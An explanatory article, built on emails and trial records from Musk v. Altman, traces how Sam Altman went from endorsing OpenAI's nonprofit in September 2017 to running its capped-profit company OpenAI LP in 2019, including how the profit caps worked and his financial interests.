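# Sam Altman's move from backing OpenAI's nonprofit to leading its capped-profit company

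## OpenAI as a nonprofit and the 2017 talks about a for-profit

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and relied on donations in its first years. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the charity that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's four founders, became OpenAI LP's chief executive. Eighteen months earlier, he had written in an email to his co-founder Elon Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

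Altman's move is unusually well documented because Musk sued him and OpenAI in 2024, and the case made years of private emails, texts and notes public. (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late.) Altman's email is hard to understand without knowing that in the three months before it, all four founders, including Altman, were negotiating to set up a for-profit.

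### A charity with startup pay

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in exchange for shares. On 25 May he emailed Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He reasoned that somebody was going to build the technology anyway, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He proposed that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation if it works". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the email from the court document.

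Altman's first sketch already combined a charity's ownership with a startup's pay. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology, five governors decide hard questions about its use, and the researchers get a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator. He wanted their upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", so that nobody would gain from pushing the research in a lucrative direction. Musk answered "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange and a February 2016 email showing that OpenAI did pay people this way. The founding team got $275,000 a year plus a 0.25 percent slice of Y Combinator stock, and newer recruits got a bonus that they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX shares. OpenAI still struggled to compete for researchers. One it was courting earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year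 at Google, and OpenAI had no stock of its own to offer.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no owners. A nonprofit can charge for its work, run a surplus, pay good salaries and even own a for-profit company, but it cannot distribute profits to shareholders. Fortune (2026) drew this distinction in reporting the views of Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law. Someone who gives a charity $10 million may get a tax deduction but will never get a share of what the money produces. The founders' emails also mention two other legal forms. A C corporation is the ordinary American company with shareholders. A public benefit corporation also has shareholders and may pay them profits, but its charter names a public purpose that the directors must weigh alongside profit. The founders usually called this a "B-corp".

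Musk had reservations about the charity from the start. When Altman sent him the plan for a Delaware nonprofit in November 2015, Musk replied that the structure did not "seem optimal" and that a standard C corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) put that reply first in a blog post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, but it is weaker evidence than the placement suggests. Musk's stated complaint was that Y Combinator stock on top of a charity's salary muddied people's incentives, and in another email that month he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) that would put any surplus into reserves. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes that second email and OpenAI's founding articles, which state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

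Altman and Musk co-chaired the new charity's board. Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, built the organisation and its engineering. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, came from Google to run the research. Shivon Zilis acted as go-between for Musk and the other founders. In the summer of 2017, Altman was still running Y Combinator full-time. He became OpenAI's chief executive only in 2019, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a court motion.

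### The computing bill

When OpenAI launched, it said publicly that its donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had asked for that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI received far less, about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to tax filings it cited. The working plan in early 2016, according to The Verge, was $20 million a year from Musk for three years, $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from everybody else.

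That was a reasonable budget for a research lab whose main cost was people, but in 2017 the founders stopped believing that people were the main cost. OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and it kept improving as they gave it more computing power. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that a big cluster of machines used to give a lab only a modest advantage, by letting it run many experiments side by side, so a university could still keep up with Google. Now, he said, engineers could use hundreds of GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) for a single experiment. He attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster a serious lab needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

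A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument with the subject line "The business of building AGI". OpenAI uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of their work during longer runs and respond to shorter ones by building a bigger model. He argued that hardware speed therefore limits which discoveries researchers can make. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing but thought researchers would find them once they could run the right experiments in about a week.

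Google's main AI group had an estimated 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, the hardware budget would have to grow exponentially every year, though there was "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

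Donors could plausibly have found the $18 million for the first step, though it was a lot for a charity that took in about $33 million in 2017. The $10 billion for the end point was out of reach, because raising it would have taken nearly three centuries at the $35 million a year that the donors had planned in 2016. Sutskever called funding the biggest piece outside the founders' direct control.

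Sutskever's $10 billion figure is weak as a forecast. It was a guess about a machine nobody knew how to build, in an email where he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But it is very good evidence of what the founders believed in July 2017, since Sutskever wrote it before there was any dispute to win. It is better evidence than OpenAI's later answer to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2025), which said the costs "would run in the billions of dollars annually", whereas Sutskever gave a total.

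When OpenAI later sought billions of dollars, Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to give the money as charity and wanted an investment with a return, as Fortune (2025) explained. A nonprofit cannot sell such an investment. Musk had another reason for doubting the nonprofit form. In December 2016, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

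### July to September 2017

The talks began on 13 July, the day after Sutskever's email, when Brockman met Musk to discuss, among other things, a merger with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips. The conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. That night Brockman texted Zilis that Musk had said a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". A week later Sutskever's regular update to Musk listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among upcoming tasks. On 21 July Musk forwarded a news story about China's ambitions in AI as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown later date.

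Altman is not on any of these July messages, but the evidence from August and September suggests that the others did not push him into the plan. On 11 August, after OpenAI's program beat top professionals at one-on-one Dota, Musk wrote to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. From then on, the founders were arguing about terms.

The first recorded clash came on 28 August, when Zilis sent Musk her notes of a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They would accept Musk having near-full control for two or three years if he put in enough hours. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company built it. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the outset, since they thought the data centre alone would cost that. Musk replied seven minutes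 later that he found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company. Around the same time, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told Musk he had held back the usual quarterly gift of $5 million to OpenAI, and Musk told him to continue. Musk was then OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so the charity went without its main donor's money while he negotiated over what would succeed it.

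Musk's terms covered shares, board seats and the top job. A text exchange between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis and *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman, but both give the same figure. OpenAI also says Musk told the others on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. That month, Birchall forwarded Musk a table of proposed holdings drawn up by Brockman and Sutskever. It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, with shares for employees as well. In a related email, copied to Altman, Brockman discussed how much of their own money he and Altman could invest.

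In an email to Sutskever shortly after midnight on 13 September, Musk asked for the right to appoint four of the company's seven directors. Sutskever had offered him three seats, with one for each of the other founders. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", words OpenAI has often quoted. The sentence continues "but this will change quickly", and Musk went on to say that the board would grow to 12 members and probably to 16, when his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes. This was a real concession, but nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have blocked new members and preserved his majority for as long as he liked.

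Musk's demand to be chief executive does not appear in that email, but there is good enough evidence for it in OpenAI's later account and in a letter of 20 September, in which Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he had made it.

According to Brockman's notes of a September call with Musk and Sutskever, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". He said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", and that he had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up". That remark is one line in another man's notes, but nobody on the call had a reason to invent it. If it is accurate, Altman suggested the legal form that the founders were about to adopt. On 15 September, at Musk's direction, Birchall registered a Delaware public benefit corporation named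 Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

But Altman had not agreed to Musk's terms. In a text that month about getting the B-corp started, Musk wrote that there was "still no word from Sam Altman". Altman explained at least part of his hesitation in an email. He wrote that he "desperately" wanted it to work with Musk, but he was worried about control and did not think "any one person should have control of the world's first AGI". He was open to creative arrangements, such as letting Musk have control up to a certain milestone. The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, quotes the email alongside Altman's courtroom recollection that Musk, when asked what would happen to control if he died, suggested it might pass to his children. The email is stronger evidence than the recollection, which Altman gave as a defendant nearly nine years later.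 In the email, he objected to Musk holding all the power but not to shareholders or profits.

Brockman had similar worries but was more open about money. In a private note that September, he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that the judge quoted both lines when she sent the case to trial.

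Nobody now disputes that Altman wanted a for-profit of some kind that summer. In its 2025 legal answer, OpenAI stated that all three of Musk's co-founders had agreed with him on setting one up. On 19 September, four days after the new corporation was formed, Brockman and Sutskever were considering their final commitment to the deal, including an agreement not to poach staff, when they decided they had made a mistake.

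## What Altman's September 2017 email said and what it could mean

Altman's email is the last and shortest of four in a thread titled "Honest Thoughts". Brockman and Sutskever started the thread at 2:08 PM on 20 September 2017 with a long email to Musk and Altman explaining why they were holding back from the deal for the new company.

### The "Honest Thoughts" thread

Their main complaint was that the planned structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but the talks had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had also said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had answered such worries by saying they could always leave. They replied that once a company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They still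 wanted him as a partner so much that they offered to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable".

In a shorter passage addressed to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever praised him as a counterbalance to Musk and said he had "stood his ground" on control when they were ready to ignore the problem. But they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", the machine-learning term for the quantity a system learns to minimise. They meant that they could not tell what he was after. They did not see why the chief executive's title was so important to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

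At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman about this passage, suggesting that he had a "fixation" with being chief executive. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman answered, "I was thinking about running for governor at the time." His answer explains the question about politics better than the one about the title. The letter is more useful for the second question. The founders were negotiating over who would run the for-profit, so Altman almost certainly wanted to be chief executive of that company.

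Brockman and Sutskever asked all four founders to meet that day and ended by looking forward to "the company that we'll create". They did not propose going back to the nonprofit. Musk raised that option nine minutes later, writing that he'd had enough and that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. At 3:08 PM he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

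Altman replied to everyone the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

The published versions of Altman's email give different times. The court exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, gives 9:17:57 AM on Thursday 21 September. OpenAI's December 2024 blog post gave 2:17 PM on 20 September, the same time it gave for both of Musk's replies. OpenAI's time can't be right, because its copy puts Altman's line after Musk's follow-up, which Musk sent at 3:08. The copy also has "even the non-solicit agreement" where the exhibit has "given the non-solicit agreement", so somebody probably retyped the thread and made mistakes. The correct time matters for interpreting the line because it means Altman had 18 hours to think before responding to Musk's threat, and knew by then that Musk had withdrawn the for-profit deal.

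### What Altman told Zilis

On the morning of 22 September, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". Altman had asked to speak to her that afternoon, and at 5:54 PM she sent Musk a summary of their conversation, which *OpenAI Email Archives* reprints.

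She reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it". He was happy that almost the whole team now knew the for-profit was off, because he wanted them to get back to work. She also reported that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages had struck him as inconsistent and at times childish. He was going to step away for 10 days to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them, and then decide how much time to give OpenAI.

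Altman was also less hopeful about donations than Brockman and Sutskever, who believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. He saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more. He said that "Holden" had been "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The Verge identifies "Holden" as Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure", in Zilis's words, but it is unclear whether the number came from Karnofsky or was Altman's guess.

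Zilis was Musk's go-between, so Altman could assume that whatever he told her would reach Musk. Her summary is therefore not independent confirmation that Altman meant what he had written the day before. But he also told her much that would not have reassured a donor, including that he might not stay very involved, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

### Brockman's notes of 6 November

Musk wanted more than statements of support for the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. When they asked whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, Zilis said he had told her it could be, but not for the next six to nine months. If so, Musk did not think the September exchange had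 settled OpenAI's structure for good. But this is weak evidence, because it is a defendant's account of what Zilis said Musk had told her. A few weeks later, according to OpenAI, Musk was trying to convince them that merging into Tesla was the only way forward.

Brockman's private notes for 6 November record a conversation between him, Altman and Sutskever. They are the best evidence of Altman's thinking that autumn, since he was talking to colleagues rather than to Musk or his staff. According to the notes, Altman wanted Musk to "stay on board, not go to war". He told the other two that if they were "not gonna be happy with the non-profit", then "let's figure out the b-corp". He had "weakly held views", which mattered far less to him than making them fully happy. Over breakfast, Brockman and Sutskever then concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". They ranked a B-corp with suitable controls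 first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do their own thing third.

Brockman also wrote in the notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's side has quoted this line ever since, and the judge cited it when she sent the case to trial. Brockman later admitted in the notes that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped for a for-profit that left him out. He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

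Fortune places the line about lying after a meeting that day at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The notes OpenAI published suggest a different order. Directly after that line, Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. Musk's reaction comes later. On that reading, Brockman was deciding what not to say rather than confessing to something he had already said. But OpenAI chose the extracts, and they include nothing that Altman said to Musk. If Fortune has the sequence right, Altman reassured Musk about the nonprofit on the same day that he offered, according to Brockman's notes, to work out a B-corp. That would be more damaging to Altman than the September email.

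OpenAI says that "commit" meant accepting Musk's October terms, and that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted. This explanation fits the draft statement reasonably well, but it fits the remark about not being honest with Musk much less well. OpenAI also claims that the two men's preference for a B-corp was no secret, which is very hard to reconcile with that remark. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reports that Brockman tried to recast his entries when OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him at the trial.

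These were Brockman's worries, whichever reading is right. When he wrote that "we" wanted the B-corp, he meant himself and Sutskever. The note about lying does not record what Altman believed in November, let alone what he had in mind on 21 September.

### Four readings of the email

The simplest reading is that Altman sincerely preferred the nonprofit. He had proposed one in 2015, he repeated his support to Zilis the next day, and he seemed relieved that the for-profit was off. But the word "remain" implies steady support, and Altman had spent the summer negotiating over a for-profit. His co-founders had also just asked him why he was so keen to have the chief executive's title. By November he called his own views weakly held. Quite possibly, he liked the nonprofit but not enough to insist on it.

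Altman also had an obvious reason to reassure Musk, who had given OpenAI most of its money and was now threatening to stop. Altman endorsed the one option that Musk had offered to fund. In November Musk complained that he had ended up providing 70 percent of OpenAI's cash contributions, which is about right. Birchall's August 2017 tally put Musk's gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, and the charity's tax returns show total revenue of about $46 million for those two years.

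But the email was a half-hearted attempt to keep a donor. Musk had asked for a firm commitment to stay, and Altman did not give one. A day later he told Musk's go-between that he was taking 10 days off to decide how involved he wanted to be. Karnofsky's possible $100 million also complicates this reading. It was about three times what Musk had given in two years, so if Altman took the figure seriously, he had a financial reason to favour the nonprofit that did not depend on Musk. Altman could also have meant the line even if he wrote it to please Musk.

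The simplest reading is that Altman was accepting the nonprofit as a fallback. By then, the plan for a for-profit with Musk had failed, and the remaining options were to keep the nonprofit or break up the group. Altman had disliked Musk's terms anyway. Bloomberg reported that he later testified he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's insistence on complete control. Brockman and Sutskever's letter supports his account, crediting him with standing his ground on the issue. Keeping the nonprofit spared him a fight over control and kept the group together.

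Brockman and Sutskever also told Musk, through Zilis, that they would like to continue with the nonprofit, and about six weeks later they concluded that they truly wanted the B-corp. Altman could likewise have supported the nonprofit in September while preferring something else. "Remain enthusiastic" is an oddly warm way to accept a second choice, but people also talk that way when they are trying to calm an argument.

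The last possibility is that Altman supported control by a nonprofit and saw no conflict with a for-profit arm underneath it. Sutskever had already mentioned keeping the nonprofit and adding a C corporation on the September call with Musk, though he found that less appealing because the corporation would not be "beholden" to the mission. The design Altman was working on the following spring also kept the nonprofit, so his position would look consistent throughout under this reading.

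However, this reading relies heavily on hindsight. In the thread, Musk had offered the nonprofit as the alternative to a startup. According to Zilis's summary, Altman was pleased that the for-profit was not happening, and Karnofsky's money depended on OpenAI not making that move. In Brockman's November notes, Altman treated "the non-profit" and "the b-corp" as alternatives. His words don't rule out a subsidiary, but there is no sign that he was thinking of one when he wrote them, and Musk had no reason to read them that way.

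### Whether the email was a promise

On 21 September 2017, Altman told Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and two of Musk's aides by email that he supported the nonprofit. The email is good evidence of what he wanted them to believe, but it can't show how strongly he felt or how long he expected to feel that way.

Altman also made no promise in this line about what OpenAI would become. He only described his attitude at the time. Even the commitment Musk had demanded was mainly that the others would stay and not use his money to launch their own startup, and Zilis described the guarantee required of Brockman and Sutskever in the same way. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went further in her closing argument, telling the jury that no evidence showed OpenAI's leaders committing to keep it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. She was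 summarizing the whole case as an advocate, but her description is fair for this one line.

Altman could still have misled Musk without promising anything. Musk had made his money conditional on the others committing to stay, and he could reasonably have taken Altman's reply as a sign that Altman agreed. The reply would have been deceptive if Altman had already been planning another for-profit, but none of the published messages from that September show him doing so. The earliest sign that he was open to one again is in Brockman's notes from 46 days later, and even then he made it depend on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. The email may well have been true when he sent it, but by 6 November it no longer fully described his position, and none of the published messages from that autumn show him telling Musk so.

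## How the capped-profit company was designed and Altman became its chief executive

### From a coin offering to capped returns

Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" after Musk suspended his quarterly donations, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. At the start of 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. Zilis later called it an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have paid up front for computing time. A charity could perhaps have held such a sale, since it needs no shareholders.

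On 21 January Altman warned Musk that people on OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the idea. He planned to present it to the whole staff the next day. On 31 January Musk rejected it, predicting "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. He thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and saw only two remedies, a major increase in donations and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla.

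Brockman replied that night, accepting Musk's decision and adding that Altman was working on "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". This is the earliest dated evidence of Altman designing a new structure himself, four months after he told Musk he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In the same email, Brockman advised that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its duty should be to humanity and the moral high ground was its biggest tool. He reported that the people they were talking to had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

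Brockman's advice is compatible with Altman's project if the new structure was going to keep the nonprofit in charge, as it eventually did. But he was writing to a donor who had just threatened to withdraw almost entirely, and in November Brockman had privately ranked a B-corp above the nonprofit. His phrase "try our best" was also not a firm commitment.

Musk left the board in February. On 25 March Zilis told him that the coin offering was off and that Altman was "thinking through an instrument" for four or five large corporations to invest. Their return would be capped at 50 times their investment, which they would receive if OpenAI built something like a money-making AGI. She said they seemed willing "just for access reasons". If so, the cap mattered little to them, because they mainly wanted the technology.

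By 23 April, when Zilis reported again, the plan had become "equity that has a fixed maximum return", sold through "a rather unique subsidiary structure". Altman hoped to move on a first round within four to six weeks, with most of the money coming from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. *OpenAI Email Archives* contains both reports. They are second-hand, but Zilis was briefing Musk on conversations she had just had and had no obvious reason to distort them.

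The first round took much longer than six weeks. On 31 August Altman sent Musk a term sheet, a summary of the proposed deal, for a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a box at the top, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It said it might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash back into research. The Verge also reports that Birchall called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" that would be hard to square with a "noble cause for humanity". He was wrong about the legal terms, which gave investors far fewer rights than usual, but people would indeed be investing in the hope of a profit.

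On 6 March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that the company existed and had raised its first round, led by Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. He said all the investors understood that they "should never expect a profit". He added, "We made Greg chairman and me CEO of the new entity", and said he was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

He attached a draft of the public announcement, in which OpenAI admitted that it hadn't "been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit", and that it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. OpenAI cut both admissions before publishing the post on 11 March. OpenAI (2019) gave the reason less plainly, saying that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance".

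### The terms of OpenAI LP

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold only a financial stake. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Fortune noted that the investors had no vote on how management ran the company.

OpenAI LP's first legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, whereas directors of an ordinary company are expected to look after its shareholders' interests. The Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, committed OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

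OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight in March 2019. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about paying investors and employees.

The payouts themselves had a ceiling. OpenAI agreed a multiple with each limited partner in advance, and for the first round of investors it was 100 times the sum invested. No published document explains why it was twice the multiple that Zilis had reported a year earlier. An investor would receive whichever was smaller, their uncapped share of the profits or the multiple times their investment:

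payout = min(uncapped share, multiple × investment)

Anything above the ceiling went to OpenAI Nonprofit. For a $10 million investment, the ceiling is $500 million with a cap of 50 times and $1 billion with a cap of 100 times. The table shows how three possible uncapped shares would be split.

| Uncapped share | Investor at 50× | Nonprofit at 50× | Investor at 100× | Nonprofit at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
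| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $300 million | $0 |
| $800 million | $500 million | $300 million | $800 million | $0 |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

In the first row the cap makes no difference, and the investor does as well as in any other startup. In the second row, the nonprofit receives $300 million less when the multiple doubles from 50 to 100.

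### Whether the caps limited anything

Critics objected that the first row was the realistic one. TechCrunch pointed out on the day of the launch that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit got anything from it. If that $10 million bought 1 percent of the company, OpenAI LP would have to earn $100 billion for its owners before the cap took effect. In 2019 it had about 100 employees and wasn't focusing on commercial products.

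OpenAI replied that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. It also called the cap "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The claim about value was only a forecast, but it explains the design. OpenAI meant the cap to apply if it built AGI and earned more than any company in history, and in any lesser outcome investors would keep their whole return.

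In hindsight, the critics were too confident about the first round. By 2025, buyers were paying prices that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which would make the 1 percent stake in the example worth $5 billion, five times its cap. Later rounds shrank the early investors' percentages, but the cap could still easily have cost them money.

The objection applies more strongly to Microsoft's terms. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. It invested $1 billion separately in July 2019. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quoted a filing in which Musk's lawyers put Microsoft's cap at 2,000 percent, or $20 billion. They also cited an internal email in which Microsoft's chief financial officer called the cap neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk's lawyers chose that line because it helped them, but it is still the view of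 a senior executive at the largest investor, and it is hard to reconcile with the spirit of a donation.

The multiples came down, as OpenAI had said they would. According to the same filing, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 with a cap of 6 times. This fits Altman's remark that year, recorded in a forum post titled *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, again with a cap of 6 times, but this cap would grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate it would double in about four years, so the longer OpenAI took to pay Microsoft, the less the cap would limit Microsoft's returns.

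Microsoft also had influence without votes, because the nonprofit formally controlled the company but could not make anyone fund it. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion in 2019, then halved it in the hope that a smaller investment would "press OpenAI to commercialize". They also said that before the 2023 deal, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the money.

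### Whether donations could have been enough

Altman said the new company was needed because donors could not supply the money. OpenAI received $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, and Microsoft's first investment alone was seven and a half times as large. But the donation total is a biased test of his claim, because from March 2019 anyone with a large sum for OpenAI could invest it instead of giving it away. Donations in 2019 and 2020 are therefore a poor guide to what a determined charity could have raised.

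Fundraising in 2018, before the company opened, is a fairer test. Altman testified that OpenAI set out to raise $100 million that year and got just under $50 million. The donors included Hoffman's foundation, the video game developer Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was probably OpenAI's best year so far, but Altman had told Zilis that Karnofsky alone might give more than twice that total. Altman was designing an investment for most of the year, though, so he may not have pushed donors as hard as he could have.

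OpenAI still had enough cash to operate when it launched the company. On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that it should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth", though he may have been counting money from the first round. He needed investors to compete with Google. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher working for Musk at Tesla, had estimated that Google's DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, which is nearly twice what OpenAI's donors gave in five years. Musk wrote on 26 December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

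All this is good evidence that donations could not have paid for the kind of lab Altman wanted to run. It is much weaker evidence for his claim to Musk in October 2022 that "we saw no alternative" to the capped-profit structure, given the capital OpenAI needed and its wish to "give the AGI to humanity". Musk had complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch", and Altman agreed in the same message that "this feels bad". Altman chose his words with some care, asking Zilis to read the message before he sent it.

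OpenAI had alternatives to the capped-profit company. It had considered the coin offering, Musk and Karpathy had wanted to attach it to Tesla, and the founders had come close to setting up a B-corp. Some of these were bad ideas, and OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla. But the nonprofit could have controlled an ordinary subsidiary with uncapped shares, which is roughly what OpenAI has now. Altman's argument for this particular structure was weaker than his strong argument that OpenAI needed investors.

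### Altman's job and his financial interest

Altman gave up the presidency of Y Combinator in March 2019, the same month OpenAI announced the new company with him as chief executive. Eighteen months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had asked him why the title of chief executive was so important to him. The only account from the time of how he got it is his phrase "we made", which does not show who made the decision or whether anyone else was considered.

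Altman did not take shares. When he sent Musk the term sheet in August 2018, he wrote that his "current thought" was to have no equity, because he wasn't doing it for the money and liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that if OpenAI seemed unlikely to build AGI but likely to build something else of value, "maybe I'd want equity then".

Turning down equity also allowed Altman to vote on payouts and on conflicts between investors and the mission, which OpenAI LP's rules barred directors with a stake from doing. Helen Toner, who was on the board when it briefly fired Altman in 2023, said in a deposition that he sat as a "supposedly independent" director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. The label was odd for a chief executive whose job included persuading investors to put in more money. There is no evidence that Altman declined shares to gain these votes.

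Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI. In the October 2022 text he told Musk, "I personally have no equity and never have," and in May 2023 he told the US Senate that he had no equity in the company. At the trial in May 2026 he confirmed that he holds an interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg, which gave no figure for it. His text to Musk was therefore accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete.

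Toner raised another conflict of interest in her deposition. She said the board learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in other companies, only after a director's dinner conversation. Altman testified that he had never received money from the fund and had held the position temporarily for tax reasons, as the only executive without OpenAI equity. He is also the largest investor in Helion, a fusion power company that OpenAI intends to buy from if its technology works. In May 2026, officials from ten states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make him disclose possible conflicts before OpenAI sells shares to the public, as AFP reported in Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*.

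Altman testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million of his own money when it started, and gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The 2016 plan called for him to contribute $10 million a year.

Under the 2017 proposal, Altman would have had as large a share of OpenAI as Brockman, whose stake was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial. Altman's move to the capped-profit company is therefore hard to explain by a wish for OpenAI shares. The job itself and the influence that came with it are more plausible personal motives.

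### The end of the caps

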